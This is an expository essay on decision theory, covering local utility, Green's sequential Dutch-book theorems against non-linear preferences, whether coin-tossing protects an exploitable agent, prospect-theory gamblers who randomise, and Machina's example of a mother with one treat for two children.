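These scores are not values of V. The fair toss, for example, has an average score of 0.5 but a V of 0.25. Only differences between scores at the same lottery matter, so we can add a constant to all of them. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) uses the constant that makes the current lottery's average score zero. At the fair toss, A and B then score 0 and M scores −0.19.

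An expected-utility maximiser has the same local utility everywhere, so one local utility is enough to predict all her choices. Green lists this as an attraction of linear preferences, because we can work out all of someone's preferences from how she feels about small gambles around her present position. But the parent's local utility at the fair toss is little help in predicting what she would do if she held A.

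Together, though, her local utilities identify the replacements she would accept whatever else is in the mixture. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* defines a stricter ranking, in which one lottery beats another only if it remains at least as good when both are mixed with any third lottery, in any proportion. The agent feels sure about these comparisons. The parent is sure only when neither child's expected benefit falls. Exchanging A for A⁺ passes this test, but exchanging A for M does not.

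Local utilities also describe attitudes to risk. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* (2021) extends a result of Machina's to outcomes with several components, such as the children's benefits. An agent dislikes added risk that leaves the average of each component unchanged if and only if her local utilities are concave. The parent's are linear, the borderline case, so she is indifferent to such risk and ranks the fair toss equally with a guaranteed 0.5 for each child.

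### Which new options earn a place in the mixture

Suppose the trader offers her an extra option while she can still choose the weights. She can tell whether it helps without recomputing the best mixture. If V is concave, meaning that a mixture is never worth less than the weighted average of its parts, the option can improve on her current best mixture only if it has a higher local-utility score than that mixture.

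The proof uses the fact that a concave function never exceeds its linear approximation. At the best mixture, every option with positive probability has the same score and no unused option scores higher, since otherwise she would gain by moving some probability to a higher-scoring option. If the new option scores no higher than those in use, then no mixture that includes it has a higher average score, so by concavity none has a higher V. If it scores higher, giving it a small enough probability improves the mixture.

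The parent's V is not concave, because a fair toss between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) is worth 0.25 to her, less than the 0.41 average of their separate values. But the logarithm of V is concave and ranks lotteries in the same way. Taking the logarithm only divides all the scores at a given lottery by the same constant, so the test still works for her.

| Option | V on its own | Score at the fair toss |
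|---|---|---|
| A = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| M = (0.31, 0.31) | 0.0961 | 0.31 |
| K = (0.45, 0.45) | 0.2025 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| (0.4, 0.7) | 0.28 | 0.55 |

K alone is worth more than twice as much as A alone, but she gives it no weight because it scores below 0.5. The option (1, 0.05) is the worst in the table by itself, but if it becomes available alongside A and B, her best choice is to give it a weight of about 0.47 and B the rest, which raises V to about 0.262. She gives A no weight because the new option combines with B slightly better than A does.

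### Pricing a small improvement

If A gets slightly better, the improvement is worth the weight on A multiplied by the rise in A's score to the parent. The improvement raises V directly, by making A better at the current weight, and it may raise V further by letting her adjust the weight. The envelope theorem, a standard result about optimisation, implies that she can ignore the adjustment when the improvement is small, because V is flat in p at the best weight and a small change of weight has almost no effect on V.

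If A goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.11), its score at the fair toss rises by 0.005. If she keeps A's weight at one half, V rises by half that amount, from 0.25 to exactly 0.2525. If she adjusts the weight to about 0.507, V is about 0.25253. Hearing about the offer before the draw therefore adds only about 0.00003 to V. The improvement from A to A⁺ is 30 times as large, but hearing about it before the draw adds about 1,400 times as much.

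The approximation can get even the direction of a large change wrong. The option (0.4, 0.7) scores 0.55 at the fair toss, so adding it to the menu helps her. But if it *replaces* A while the weight stays at one half, the children expect 0.25 and 0.8, and V falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The score is reliable when the new option gets a small weight, but here it gets a weight of one half.

Corner solutions, where one lottery gets all the weight, need separate treatment. Suppose A gives the children (0.9, 0.5), so that she chooses it outright. B then has no weight, so by the envelope theorem a small improvement to B adds nothing to V. This holds if the second child's benefit under B rises from 0.9 to 0.94. If it rises to 1, the best weight on B becomes about 0.06 and V rises from 0.45 to about 0.452.

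If V is not concave, and relabelling its values cannot make it so, the score test can fail completely. Consider a parent who wants at least one child to excel and values a lottery at the sum of the squares of the children's expected benefits. The fair toss between A and B is the worst mixture of the two, worth 0.5 when A and B are each worth 0.82, yet it looks optimal because both options have the same score there. If she takes A, she would be better off switching to the option (0.2, 1), which is worth 1.04, yet that option scores only 0.56 against A's 1.64.

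V must also be smooth. The parent who looks only at the lower expected benefit has no local utility at the fair toss, because her V has a kink where the two expectations are equal. At that point, raising one child's expected benefit by 0.01 leaves V unchanged, but reducing either child's by 0.01 lowers V by 0.01.

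## How offers made after the draw build a Dutch book

Before the draw, the parent refuses to let M = (0.31, 0.31) take the place of A in the fair toss. After the draw she accepts it, and this is enough for a trader to lead her to a sure loss:

1. She starts with K = (0.45, 0.45), which she values at 0.2025. The trader offers her a fair toss between A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.9) in exchange. She values the toss at 0.25, so she accepts.
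2. The coin lands, and she holds A or B. She values either one at 0.09.
3. The trader offers her M for whichever one she holds. She values M at 0.0961, so she accepts again.

Each child now gets 0.31 instead of 0.45, however the coin landed. The trader has recovered the A or B he handed over and keeps the difference between K and M, which is 0.14 per child.

The parent would have refused the whole scheme if he had proposed it before the draw, because replacing both A and B with M would give her M for certain instead of the toss and lower V from 0.25 to 0.0961. After the draw, she considers only the half that applies to the lottery she holds.

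He can continue from M, because her comparisons stay the same when he multiplies every benefit by the same factor. He can offer her a toss between (0.62, 0.069) and (0.069, 0.62), then trade her about 0.214 per child for the result. A third round leaves each child with about 0.147, less than a third of what K provided.

### Acceptable manipulations

Green gives the general form of the scheme. His outcomes are sums of money, and he assumes that V is continuous and respects dominance, which means the agent always prefers a lottery that dominates another. One lottery dominates another if, for every sum, it has at least as good a chance of paying that much or more, and for some sum it has a better chance.

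Suppose the agent holds a lottery that resolves in stages, and the first stage leaves her with L₁ with probability p₁, L₂ with probability p₂, and so on. A manipulation specifies a replacement Lᵢ′ for each Lᵢ, which the trader offers her if she ends up with Lᵢ. The manipulation is acceptable if V(Lᵢ′) ≥ V(Lᵢ) for every i. The replacements can themselves resolve in stages, with further offers along the way, and a longer manipulation is acceptable if each of its steps is. If the agent starts with something else, such as a sum of money, the trader must first get her to exchange it for the staged lottery, so she must like that lottery at least as much as what she has.

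This definition compares lotteries one branch at a time. Viewed from before the draw, she has exchanged the mixture p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … for p₁L₁′ + p₂L₂′ + …, and acceptability does not require the new mixture to be as good as the old one.

An expected-utility maximiser's V is linear, so the new mixture is always at least as good for her as the old one. It follows that if V satisfies independence, no acceptable manipulation leads the agent to a lottery that her original one dominates (Green's Theorem 1).

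### Starting from something certain

Theorem 4 applies to an agent with a preference for mixing, who prefers some mixture F = αF₁ + (1−α)F₂ to both F₁ and F₂. Let c(F) be the certainty equivalent of F, the sum of money she ranks equally with it. Since she prefers F, c(F) is larger than both c(F₁) and c(F₂).

Now suppose she has c(F) for certain. The trader exchanges it for F, whose first stage decides between F₁ and F₂. If she gets F₁, he replaces it with c(F₁), and if she gets F₂, with c(F₂). She finds every step acceptable, but she ends up with less than c(F) either way.

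The parent's outcomes are pairs of benefits, but guaranteed equal benefits can serve as money. A lottery of value V is as good to her as a guaranteed √V for each child. The fair toss is equivalent to 0.5 each, and A and B are each equivalent to 0.3 each. By Green's construction, the trader could move her from 0.5 to 0.3 through trades that leave her indifferent. K and M lie between these limits, so she strictly prefers to make each trade. The trader's maximum profit is the difference between what the mixture is worth to her and what its parts are worth, so her possible loss increases with her gain from mixing.

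Theorem 3 covers the remaining case, in which V is quasi-convex. If the agent starts with a sure sum w, no acceptable manipulation leads to a lottery that w dominates. To see why, suppose she strictly prefers the staged lottery to w. Because V is quasi-convex, at least one branch is as good as the whole lottery and therefore better than w. If that branch comes up, she'll accept only a replacement that is at least as good. The replacement may itself resolve in stages, but then at least one of its branches is as good as the replacement, and so on to the end. So there is a positive probability that she finishes with a lottery she prefers to w, and that lottery must include a chance of more than w.

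The weighted-utility agent, who makes Allais's choices but never gains from mixing, may lose by trading, but the trader can't guarantee that she will. She values a chance q of $4,000 at q/(2−q) and $3,000 for certain at 0.7. Suppose she starts with $3,000 and the trader offers her, in exchange, a fair toss between a 95% chance and a 75% chance of $4,000. Together these give her an 85% chance, which she values at about 0.739, so she accepts. If she gets the 75% chance, she values it at 0.6, and the trader can buy it back for less than $3,000. But if she gets the 95% chance, she values it at about 0.905 and won't sell it for $3,000 or less.

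So, if the agent starts with something certain, a trader can lead her to a sure loss exactly when her preferences fail quasi-convexity, meaning that she sometimes wants to randomise. The reply that an agent should toss a coin is therefore at least relevant to the agents who need it, since an agent who never wants to toss one is safe from a sure loss when her starting point is certain.

Green considers the two theorems a strong argument for quasi-convexity. He also suggests that if people learn their preferences from experience, those who like mixing would regret the results of the trades and eventually lose that preference. That would only happen if they often met such traders, and many people who like to settle things by a coin toss have presumably never met one.

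### Starting from a risk

A quasi-convex agent can lose this protection if she starts with a lottery. By Theorem 2, for any V that violates independence, there is some risky endowment from which the trader can exploit her, provided he can observe its outcome.

When independence fails, there are two equally good lotteries F and G, and a third lottery H, such that the agent prefers aG + (1−a)H to aF + (1−a)H. Suppose she starts with aF + (1−a)H. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace F with G less a small charge. She strictly prefers the mixture with G, so she agrees if the charge is small enough. If the draw gives her H, no further trade takes place. Otherwise she holds G less the charge, and the trader offers to return F. She ranks F equally with the full G, so she prefers F to what she holds, and she'll agree even if he keeps a little of F. She ends up with slightly less than the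 F she started with. The trader can also take a little from H in the first exchange, so that she loses on either branch.

He must be able to observe the draw because he returns F exactly when she would have had it anyway. If he couldn't observe it, he could only offer her lotteries independent of her original one. Suppose he took a 50% chance of $10 from someone and gave her an independent 50% chance of $9 in return. Her original lottery dominates the new one, but a quarter of the time he would collect nothing and owe her $9. He would make 50 cents on average, but he could rely on making money only by dealing with many people.

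Green notes that Menahem Yaari had already stated a very similar theorem, and cites Yaari's 1985 lecture at Northwestern University, later printed as *On the Role of "Dutch Books" in the Theory of Choice Under Risk* (1998). Yaari, like Green, used Dutch books to restrict preferences instead of beliefs. (Readers who look up Theorem 2 should know that its last clause, as printed, has the dominance the wrong way round.)

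Yudkowsky (2008) gives an example of the same construction in *The Allais Paradox*. Many people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but also prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. Suppose such a person plays a two-stage game. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, the position of a switch at 12:05 determines her prize. The safe setting pays $24,000, and the risky setting gives her a 33/34 chance of $27,000.

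The switch starts on the safe setting, so she begins with a 34% chance of $24,000. Before noon, she pays a penny to move it to the risky setting, which gives her a 33% chance of $27,000 instead. If the die then shows 34 or less, she is choosing between a certain $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and she pays another penny to move the switch back. She ends up with the lottery she started with, less one penny if the die ended the game and two pennies if it didn't. In Theorem 2's notation, F is $24,000, G is the 33/34 chance of $27,000 and H is nothing.

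One commenter under the post would happily pay both pennies and compares them to insurance premiums, which people don't regret paying when they stay healthy. But paying both pennies leaves the switch where it started and, unlike a premium, provides no cover against a loss.

The trade also works on the weighted-utility agent, even though she gains nothing from mixing lotteries. Suppose she has a 25% chance of $3,000, which she values at 0.1. The trader offers to replace the $3,000 prize with an 80% chance of $4,000. This gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 overall, which she values at about 0.111, so she accepts. If the first stage succeeds, she holds an 80% chance of $4,000, which she values at about 0.667. The trader then offers her a 98% chance of $3,000 instead, which she values at about 0.673, so she accepts again. The two trades reduce her overall chance of $3,000 from 25% to 24.5%. The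 trader never loses money and makes $15 on average.

This way of staging Allais's choices is older than Green's paper. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces it to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 split Allais's problem into two stages and showed that a person who makes the usual choices can't also be dynamically consistent. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, list Raiffa among those who suggest that violating independence leads to inconsistent plans and leaves people exploitable.

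Theorem 2 is a limited objection to non-linear preferences because it proves only that a suitable endowment exists for each agent who has them. Green concludes that we can't dismiss quasi-convex preferences on this ground unless people actually have those endowments. Most people's wealth is risky, and a modest chance of a prize is enough for someone who makes Allais's choices. It is harder to find a trader who can watch that chance resolve in two stages and change the terms in between. The parent is easier to exploit because she can start with something as ordinary as a guaranteed benefit for each child.

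### Books made of simultaneous bets

Agents who are safe under Theorem 3 can still have preferences that leave them worse off when they hold several bets at once. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, define a book as a set of such preferences in which the agent prefers f₁ to g₁, f₂ to g₂ and so on, but the f's together pay less than the g's whatever happens. They treat the value of money as linear, which they consider reasonable for small stakes.

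In one example, one bet pays $20 if a coin lands heads and another pays $20 if the same coin lands tails. Suppose an agent gives each side of the coin a weight of less than 0.45, so she would rather have $9 than either bet. If she takes $9 instead of each bet, she gets $18, although the two bets together would have paid $20 for certain.

The pessimistic rank-dependent agent has such preferences if her utility is linear over these sums. Her weighting function, f(q) = q/(2−q), gives a one-half chance a weight of only one third. Yet her preferences are quasi-convex, so by Theorem 3 no acceptable manipulation can lead her from a certain $20 to a sure loss. These results are compatible because an agent who holds both bets already has $20 for certain. If the trader offers her $9 for the heads bet, accepting would leave her with $9 on heads and $29 on tails. She values that at 9 + 20/3, or about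 $15.67, so she refuses. She loses money only if she values each bet in isolation, ignoring that she holds the other.

The same can happen to an agent who overweights small chances. A $1 bet on one number at roulette has a 1 in 37 chance of a $35 profit and otherwise loses the dollar. If she gives that chance a weight of more than 1/36, she likes each of the 37 bets on its own, but placing all of them loses $1 for certain. Diecidue and Wakker explain that a single bet appeals to her because it makes a win possible, and later bets add less because she already has a chance of winning.

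They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent avoids every such book only if she maximises expected value under some set of probabilities. They think this requirement is too strong when one bet makes up for the losses of another. If agents only have to avoid books made up of comonotonic bets, meaning bets whose payoffs never move in opposite directions from one state to another, then the agents who meet the requirement are exactly the rank-dependent ones. They consider rank-dependent utility mainly a description of how people choose and make no strong claim that it is rational.

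Simultaneous bets add payoffs that the agent receives together, whereas a manipulation in Green's scheme mixes lotteries of which she receives only one. A simultaneous book also requires no assumption about how the agent chooses over time. Diecidue and Wakker deliberately chose simultaneous bets because authors who describe sequential books sometimes leave their assumptions about dynamic choice unstated.

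### What the sequential book assumes

The main assumption is separability. When the parent holds A and the trader offers M, she compares them using the same V as at the start and ignores the B she might have had. Dekel, Safra and Segal contrast two views of this step. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra apply the same V before and after the draw. Machina derives the agent's later preferences from her earlier ones and the risks she has already borne, so her later choices always agree with her plan. On Machina's view, the parent would still judge M by its effect on the whole toss and would refuse it.

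Gul and Lantto find Machina's criticism of full separability compelling, but they propose a weaker requirement. If an option was among the best at the start and is still available later, and the later menu contains nothing new, then choosing it must still be among the best things to do. They prove that an agent whose plans follow a continuous ranking that respects dominance meets this requirement only if her preferences satisfy betweenness, which rules out any preference for mixing.

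The parent violates this condition. Suppose she could have had A, B or a fair toss from the start, and she gets the same menu again after a coin has favoured A. The fair toss is still available and should still be a best choice. But if she tosses again, A's overall chance falls to a quarter, and her original prospect is worth 0.21 instead of 0.25. Gul and Lantto remark that cases like Machina's mother seem to depend on fairness in dividing an indivisible prize, and may matter less to a theory of rational choice under risk. That gives an excuse to the parent but not to an agent with cautious expected utility, who likes mixing even when only her own money is involved.

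The trader also needs the parent to be myopic, taking each offer as if it were the last. Lotito illustrates myopia with Peter Hammond's example of a man who starts taking a drug, intending to stop before it harms him, but by then is addicted and prefers to continue. The parent makes a similar mistake when she accepts the toss because it is worth 0.25 to her, since she'll then sell the result for something worth 0.0961. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and keep K. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post would leave the switch alone for the same reason.

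The trader must know her preferences too, though not very precisely. Once she holds A or B, she'll accept any guaranteed equal benefit above 0.3 per child, and he profits from anything below 0.45. If his first offer is too low, he can raise it. But she may refuse every offer that would give him a profit, in which case he has given away a total benefit of 1 in return for 0.9. He needs no private information about the coin, because he makes the same offer whichever way it lands.

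Finally, the trader must be able to make his second offer between the draw and the payout. If the children received their benefits as soon as the coin landed, he would have nothing left to buy back. Green's agent accepts or rejects each offer, but when the parent holds A and the trader offers M, she could toss a coin to choose between them.

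## Whether tossing another coin stops the exploitation

The trader profits only if the parent gives up whatever the first coin gave her. When she holds A = (0.9, 0.1) and he offers M = (0.31, 0.31), she accepts if she can only accept or refuse. If she may instead toss a second coin that lets her keep A with probability q, the children expect 0.31 + 0.59q and 0.31 − 0.21q. Their product is largest at q ≈ 0.475, where it is about 0.124. This is more than she gets from either A or M on its own, so tossing is her best reply.

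Tossing another coin doesn't help her earlier either, when the trader first offers the fair toss in exchange for K = (0.45, 0.45). The more probability she puts on the fair toss instead of K, the higher both children's expected benefits, so she gives up K for certain.

### What the second coin achieves

The second coin removes the sure loss. At the start, she now has about a 24% chance of ending up with A, a 24% chance of B, and a 52% chance of M. When she keeps A or B, one child gets 0.9, twice what K provided.

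She has still made a bad trade. Viewed from the start, each child's expected benefit is now about 0.400 instead of 0.45, and she values that prospect at 0.160, compared with 0.2025 for K. The trader's gain is no longer certain, but he is still ahead by almost 0.1 on average. He loses a total benefit of 0.1 when she keeps what the first coin gave her and gains 0.28 when she doesn't.

No other single offer would bring back the sure loss. Suppose he offers a replacement for A that gives the children expected benefits x and y, both positive but below 0.45. She gives up A outright only if A scores no higher than the replacement under the local utility at the replacement. A scores 0.9y + 0.1x and the replacement scores 2xy. Since x is below 0.45, 2xy is less than 0.9y, so A scores higher and she keeps it with positive probability.

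Although the second coin protects a parent against being certain to accept a poor offer, it also exposes her to worse offers that she would otherwise have refused. If she can only answer yes or no, she refuses (0.25, 0.25), because it would lower V from 0.09 to 0.0625. If she can toss a coin, she accepts it with probability 0.36, which improves the second child's prospects enough to raise V to about 0.103. With the coin, she has some chance of accepting any guaranteed equal benefit above 0.18 per child, whereas without it she refuses any below 0.3.

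### Two offers that defeat the coin

A defender of non-linear preferences needs the coin to work against every trader, not just one who offers M. According to a commenter, the forum post *the case for convexity* claims that no utility function over lotteries, convex or concave, leaves an agent open to a Dutch book. The commenter mainly objects that the post constructs only one failed book, for one problem. The post apparently concedes that this isn't a proof, but the commenter thinks it isn't even evidence, since one case among so many gives no information about the others.

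The commenter also disputes the example. In it, the agent's utility depends on whether two balls match, and what matters is learning about the first ball. The commenter argues that the relevant lotteries are therefore over pairs of balls, and that the problem doesn't reduce to lotteries over the first ball alone. If that is right, the example doesn't test a preference for mixing.

The main objection is correct, and the parent example shows why. The trader can replace his single offer with two:

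1. The parent holds A, and he offers (0.6, 0.2) for it. If she keeps A with probability q, the children expect 0.6 + 0.3q and 0.2 − 0.1q, so V is 0.12 − 0.03q². The best q is zero, and she accepts outright.
2. She holds (0.6, 0.2), and he offers (0.4, 0.4). If she keeps what she has with probability q, V is 0.16 − 0.04q². The best q is again zero, and she accepts outright.

If the first coin favoured B, he makes the mirror-image offers. Either way, each child ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.45. She could have tossed another coin at every step but never had a reason to.

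The coin fails here because the steps are small. The bonus from mixing A with a replacement is proportional to the first child's loss times the second child's gain. For M, that product is 0.59 × 0.21, or about 0.124, while M alone beats A by only 0.0061. For (0.6, 0.2), the product is 0.03, and the replacement beats A by the same amount. If the trader halves his steps, each one improves V by roughly half as much, but the bonus from mixing falls to a quarter.

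In general, the parent gives up (c₁, c₂) for (d₁, d₂) without a toss if and only if c₁/d₁ + c₂/d₂ ≤ 2. A trader who starts from A and chooses his intermediate offers well can, with n offers, bring her down to a guaranteed benefit per child of

[(0.9^(1/n) + 0.1^(1/n)) / 2]^n.

This is 0.5 with one offer, 0.4 with two, about 0.365 with three and about 0.319 with ten. As n grows, it approaches 0.3, the limit for a parent who can't toss a coin. The same method should work against any smooth V that favours mixing, because V is almost linear over a small enough step, and an agent with a linear V gains nothing by tossing a coin.

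So randomising doesn't protect a myopic parent from a trader who plans around it. *The case for convexity* is wrong if it is meant to apply to her. *On The Independence Axiom* denies that dropping independence leads to exploitability, and that claim is also too broad unless it excludes agents who treat each offer as if it were the last.

### When the trader repeats his offer

A trader who doesn't know the parent's preferences well enough to plan small steps can offer M again. If the parent kept A after tossing the second coin, she is back where she was before that toss. If she is myopic, she ignores that toss and tosses again, with the same 0.475 probability of keeping A.

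| Offers of M | Chance that she still holds A or B | Each child's expected benefit, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.315 |

The agent's chance of avoiding a loss after n offers is 0.475 to the power n, and her expected benefit falls towards 0.31. A loss never becomes certain, but after five offers its probability is about 98%, which is hardly better for her than a sure loss.

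The trader lets her toss again only if she still holds A or B. She would also like another toss after the coin has given her M, because she values M at 0.0961 and a good mixture of A and M at 0.124, but by then the exchange is over. Because accepting is final and refusing isn't, repeated tossing leaves her with M.

Repeating a poor offer also makes her likely to accept it eventually. If the trader offers (0.25, 0.25) ten times, she accepts at some point with probability 0.99. If he offers 0.19 per child, she accepts each time with a probability of only about 0.08, but over fifty offers the probability that she accepts rises to 0.98. A parent who could only say yes or no would have refused all fifty and kept A.

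### If she knows which offer is the last

Foresight protects her better than the coin does. Suppose she holds A, knows how many times the trader will offer M, and correctly predicts how she will respond each time. She then does best to keep A until the last offer and mix only once.

The proof works backwards from the last offer. Nothing follows that offer, so she keeps A with probability q* ≈ 0.475, her best weight on A. If she keeps A with probability r at the offer before it, she will finish with A with probability r × q*, and with M otherwise. V rises as the chance of finishing with A increases from 0 to q*, so the best r is 1. Every earlier offer presents the same problem, because if she keeps A, she will again finish with it with probability q*. Ten offers therefore do her no more harm than one. The proof assumes only that the parent accepts reduction and that V has a single peak as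 the weight on A varies.

Foresight also helps her against the two-step scheme. If she knows that she would exchange (0.6, 0.2) for (0.4, 0.4), she treats the first offer as an offer of (0.4, 0.4). If she refuses it and the trader then leaves her alone, she keeps A with a probability of about 0.27, and the loss is no longer certain.

A parent with this much foresight wouldn't have given up K, because she would see that the children could then expect only 0.400 each. The second coin is useful to her when she starts with less. Suppose her endowment is 0.35 per child and she knows the trader will offer M once after the toss. If she could only say yes or no to M, she would foresee finishing with 0.31 per child and refuse the toss. With the second coin, she can accept the toss and raise each child's expected benefit from 0.35 to 0.400.

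The protection disappears if another offer is certain to follow every refusal. When she faces an offer, let c be the chance that she will never sell A. If c were above q*, she would rather sell now with some probability, so she won't let c exceed q*. But c is the product of her chances of refusing this offer and each of the endless offers after it. If c were positive, then after enough refusals the product of the remaining chances would be close to 1, and therefore above q*. So c must be zero, and she is certain to sell A eventually, even though she foresees everything. She can't put off mixing until the last offer, because there isn't one, and she wouldn't keep to a plan to mix now and refuse from then on, because she would want to mix again at the next offer.

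She doesn't need to know exactly when the offers will stop. Suppose each refusal brings another offer with probability 0.9. She can then keep A with a probability of about 0.90 each time, so that her overall chance of finishing with it is exactly q*. This works for any probability of another offer below 1, so unlimited offers are dangerous to a foresighted parent only if she is sure they will never end. A myopic parent is in danger even when the probability of another offer is well below 1.

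### Green's use of the power to randomise

According to the randomising defence, people who like mixing can keep their preferences by tossing a coin. Green draws nearly the opposite conclusion in the last sentence of the paper. After arguing from the sequential book that preferences should be quasi-convex, Green adds that the book supports earlier arguments for quasi-convexity, including some based on people's ability "to randomize their choices" and so obtain any mixture of the available options.

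Green doesn't spell out that argument. One reading is that nobody needs to buy a mixture, because anyone with access to both A and B can toss a coin between them for free. This shows that an agent can satisfy a taste for mixing without paying, but not that she shouldn't have that taste. *Deliberately Stochastic* bases a theory of choice on agents who toss coins in this way.

The remark is more persuasive if it is about what happens after the toss. If B is still available after a coin has favoured A, a parent who uses the same V as before would rather toss again, like Machina's mother. The same is true after every toss, so she never has a reason to settle on an outcome. An agent with quasi-convex preferences avoids this, because she never gains by tossing. On this reading, the power to randomise makes a preference for mixing hard to act on.

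That still doesn't refute the preference, because the problem comes from applying V afresh after each toss, which makes the same separability assumption that the trader relies on. If she treated the first toss as final, she would stop there.

### Gamblers who may toss a coin

The parent gets into trouble because a trader designs offers for her, but a similar agent in the economics of gambling can get into trouble without one. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack study people who follow cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of choice under risk. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Like rank-dependent agents, they also apply a weighting function, usually inverse-S-shaped, to the probabilities of gains and losses.

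Ebert and Strack first show that, if an agent's probability weighting is strong enough compared with her loss aversion, there is always some small gamble she wants to take, even if it loses money on average. For example, suppose a gamble has a 5% chance of winning 95 cents and a 95% chance of losing 5 cents, and she counts each cent lost as 2.25 cents. One version of Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, with its parameter at 0.65, turns the 5% into about 12% and the 95% into about 82%. She then values the possible win at about 11.5 cents and the possible loss at about 9.3 cents, so she takes the gamble.

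In a casino where her wealth can drift up or down continuously, she can create such gambles herself by planning to play until she has either a small loss or a large gain. A naive gambler doesn't foresee that she will abandon this plan. After the small loss, another such plan looks attractive, so she continues. Ebert and Strack prove that she never stops voluntarily, whatever her current wealth and however unfavourable the game. If the odds are against her, she plays until she is bankrupt. The same reasoning implies that a naive investor never exercises an option to buy an asset, even when exercising it at once would earn a sure profit.

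Ebert and Strack consider these predictions unrealistic and a problem for the theory. The result depends on the casino always offering the gambler a sufficiently lopsided gamble. In the casino Nicholas Barberis proposed in 2012, which has five rounds of even-money bets, she runs out of ways to construct such a gamble as the last round approaches. But she never stops if each round is a bet on a single roulette number, no matter how few rounds there are.

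Ebert and Strack's gambler can't toss a coin to decide whether to stop. Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017) let her do so in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, and find that she may then stop voluntarily. Tse's doctoral thesis (2016) gives a version of the argument, which begins by proving, under mild conditions, that a gambler who likes one of Ebert and Strack's plans does even better if she sometimes stops immediately instead of starting it.

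For example, she values the 95-cent gamble at about 2.3 cents if she always plays. If she tosses a weighted coin and stays out a quarter of the time, the prospect is worth about 3.4 cents to her. The coin reduces the weight she gives to losing from about 0.82 to 0.57, but the weight she gives to winning only from about 0.12 to 0.10.

This improvement doesn't show that she would stop, since some other plan might be better still. Tse therefore works out the best overall distribution of winnings in two simplified cases. In both, that distribution includes a positive probability of finishing with exactly the starting wealth. A gambler can achieve this by tossing a coin at the outset and leaving if it lands heads, and a naive gambler may do so.

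The coin then has the opposite effect on the naive gambler from the one it had on the parent. Suppose she tosses it every time her wealth returns to the starting level. In the continuous model this happens infinitely often in any interval, however short, so the coin almost certainly lands on leaving straight away. Whether repeated tossing helps depends on which choice the agent can't undo, which is accepting M for the parent and leaving the casino for the gambler.

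Henderson and colleagues show that tossing a coin can lead a naive gambler to stop, but not that it always will. Several stopping rules produce the same best distribution, and some of them use no coin. A naive gambler who follows one of the rules without a coin keeps playing, as Ebert and Strack predicted. Tse gets a definite prediction only by requiring the gambler's decision at each moment to depend on her current wealth alone.

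Even then, the coin may help only gamblers who are ahead. In an example with Tversky and Kahneman's functions and a reference level of 1, the gambler may stop once her wealth exceeds about 1.015, but she never stops below that. If she starts lower and never reaches that level, she loses everything. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, add a deadline to the model and still find that naive gamblers commonly fail to stop their losses.

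Randomising can also bring people into the casino. In Tse's two-round version of Barberis's model, a gambler with certain preferences stays out if she has no coin to toss, but enters with probability 0.47 if she has one. If she is naive and enters, she leaves after a win and plays again after a loss. Like the parent who gives some weight to (0.25, 0.25), she uses the coin to take a chance on something she would have refused outright.

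A gambler who can commit to a plan benefits from tossing a coin, at least judged by her preferences at the start. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* traces this benefit to the failure of quasi-convexity, the same feature that exposes an agent to Green's Dutch book. It also shows that she may not need a coin, because a plan that depends on her past wins and losses is equivalent to randomising between plans that don't.

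Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, work out the best plan for a gambler with cumulative prospect theory (CPT) preferences when the odds favour the house. She keeps playing while her wealth is close to its highest point so far, tosses a coin to decide whether to leave after a moderate fall, and always leaves after a large one. She tolerates smaller losses than she would in a fair game, and if the odds are bad enough she doesn't enter.

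## What changes if the agent keeps to the draw

The second coin protects the parent poorly because she judges every offer as if the first toss had never happened. She could instead keep to the result of the first toss. The best-known argument for doing so uses Machina's (1989) example of a mother with one treat and two children, from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*.

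Wakker (1997) retells the story in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* Before the toss, the mother announces that Abbie will get the treat on heads and Ben on tails. The coin lands heads, and Ben asks for another toss on the grounds that his mother prefers a toss to choosing a winner herself, and that giving Abbie the treat now would be choosing a winner.

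The mother refuses to toss the coin again because Ben has already had his chance. She wanted the children to have equal chances, and they did until the coin landed. Another toss would give Ben the better chance overall.

### Preferences that take account of past risks

Machina argues that an agent with non-linear preferences should keep counting a risk she has run, even if nothing came of it. The risk is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", in the words Lotito quotes, but it is still relevant. To judge an option after the draw, the agent substitutes it for what the draw gave her in the original lottery and applies V to the whole lottery.

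Suppose the fair toss has given the parent A = (0.9, 0.1), when it could have given her B = (0.1, 0.9). She then values an outcome (x, y) in place of A at

V(½(x, y) + ½B) = ¼(x + 0.1)(y + 0.9).

Keeping A is worth 0.25, tossing again between A and B 0.21, taking M = (0.31, 0.31) about 0.124, and switching to B 0.09, so the agent keeps A. Wakker gives the mother the same ranking, with the treat for Abbie first, another toss second, and the treat for Ben last.

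The formula credits each child with the benefit B would have brought, so the second child no longer looks badly off. Another parent with the same V, who received A as a gift and never ran any risk, would accept M.

Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, look at a similar case from the loser's side. A random device gives a whole pie to one of two players, and the first player can then accept or reject the result. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. Suppose the device gives the pie to the other player. The first player would lose nothing by rejecting the result, and if she looks only at the outcome, it could hardly be more unequal. But if she cares about what each player could expect before the draw, she accepts, because she had an equal chance of getting the whole pie.

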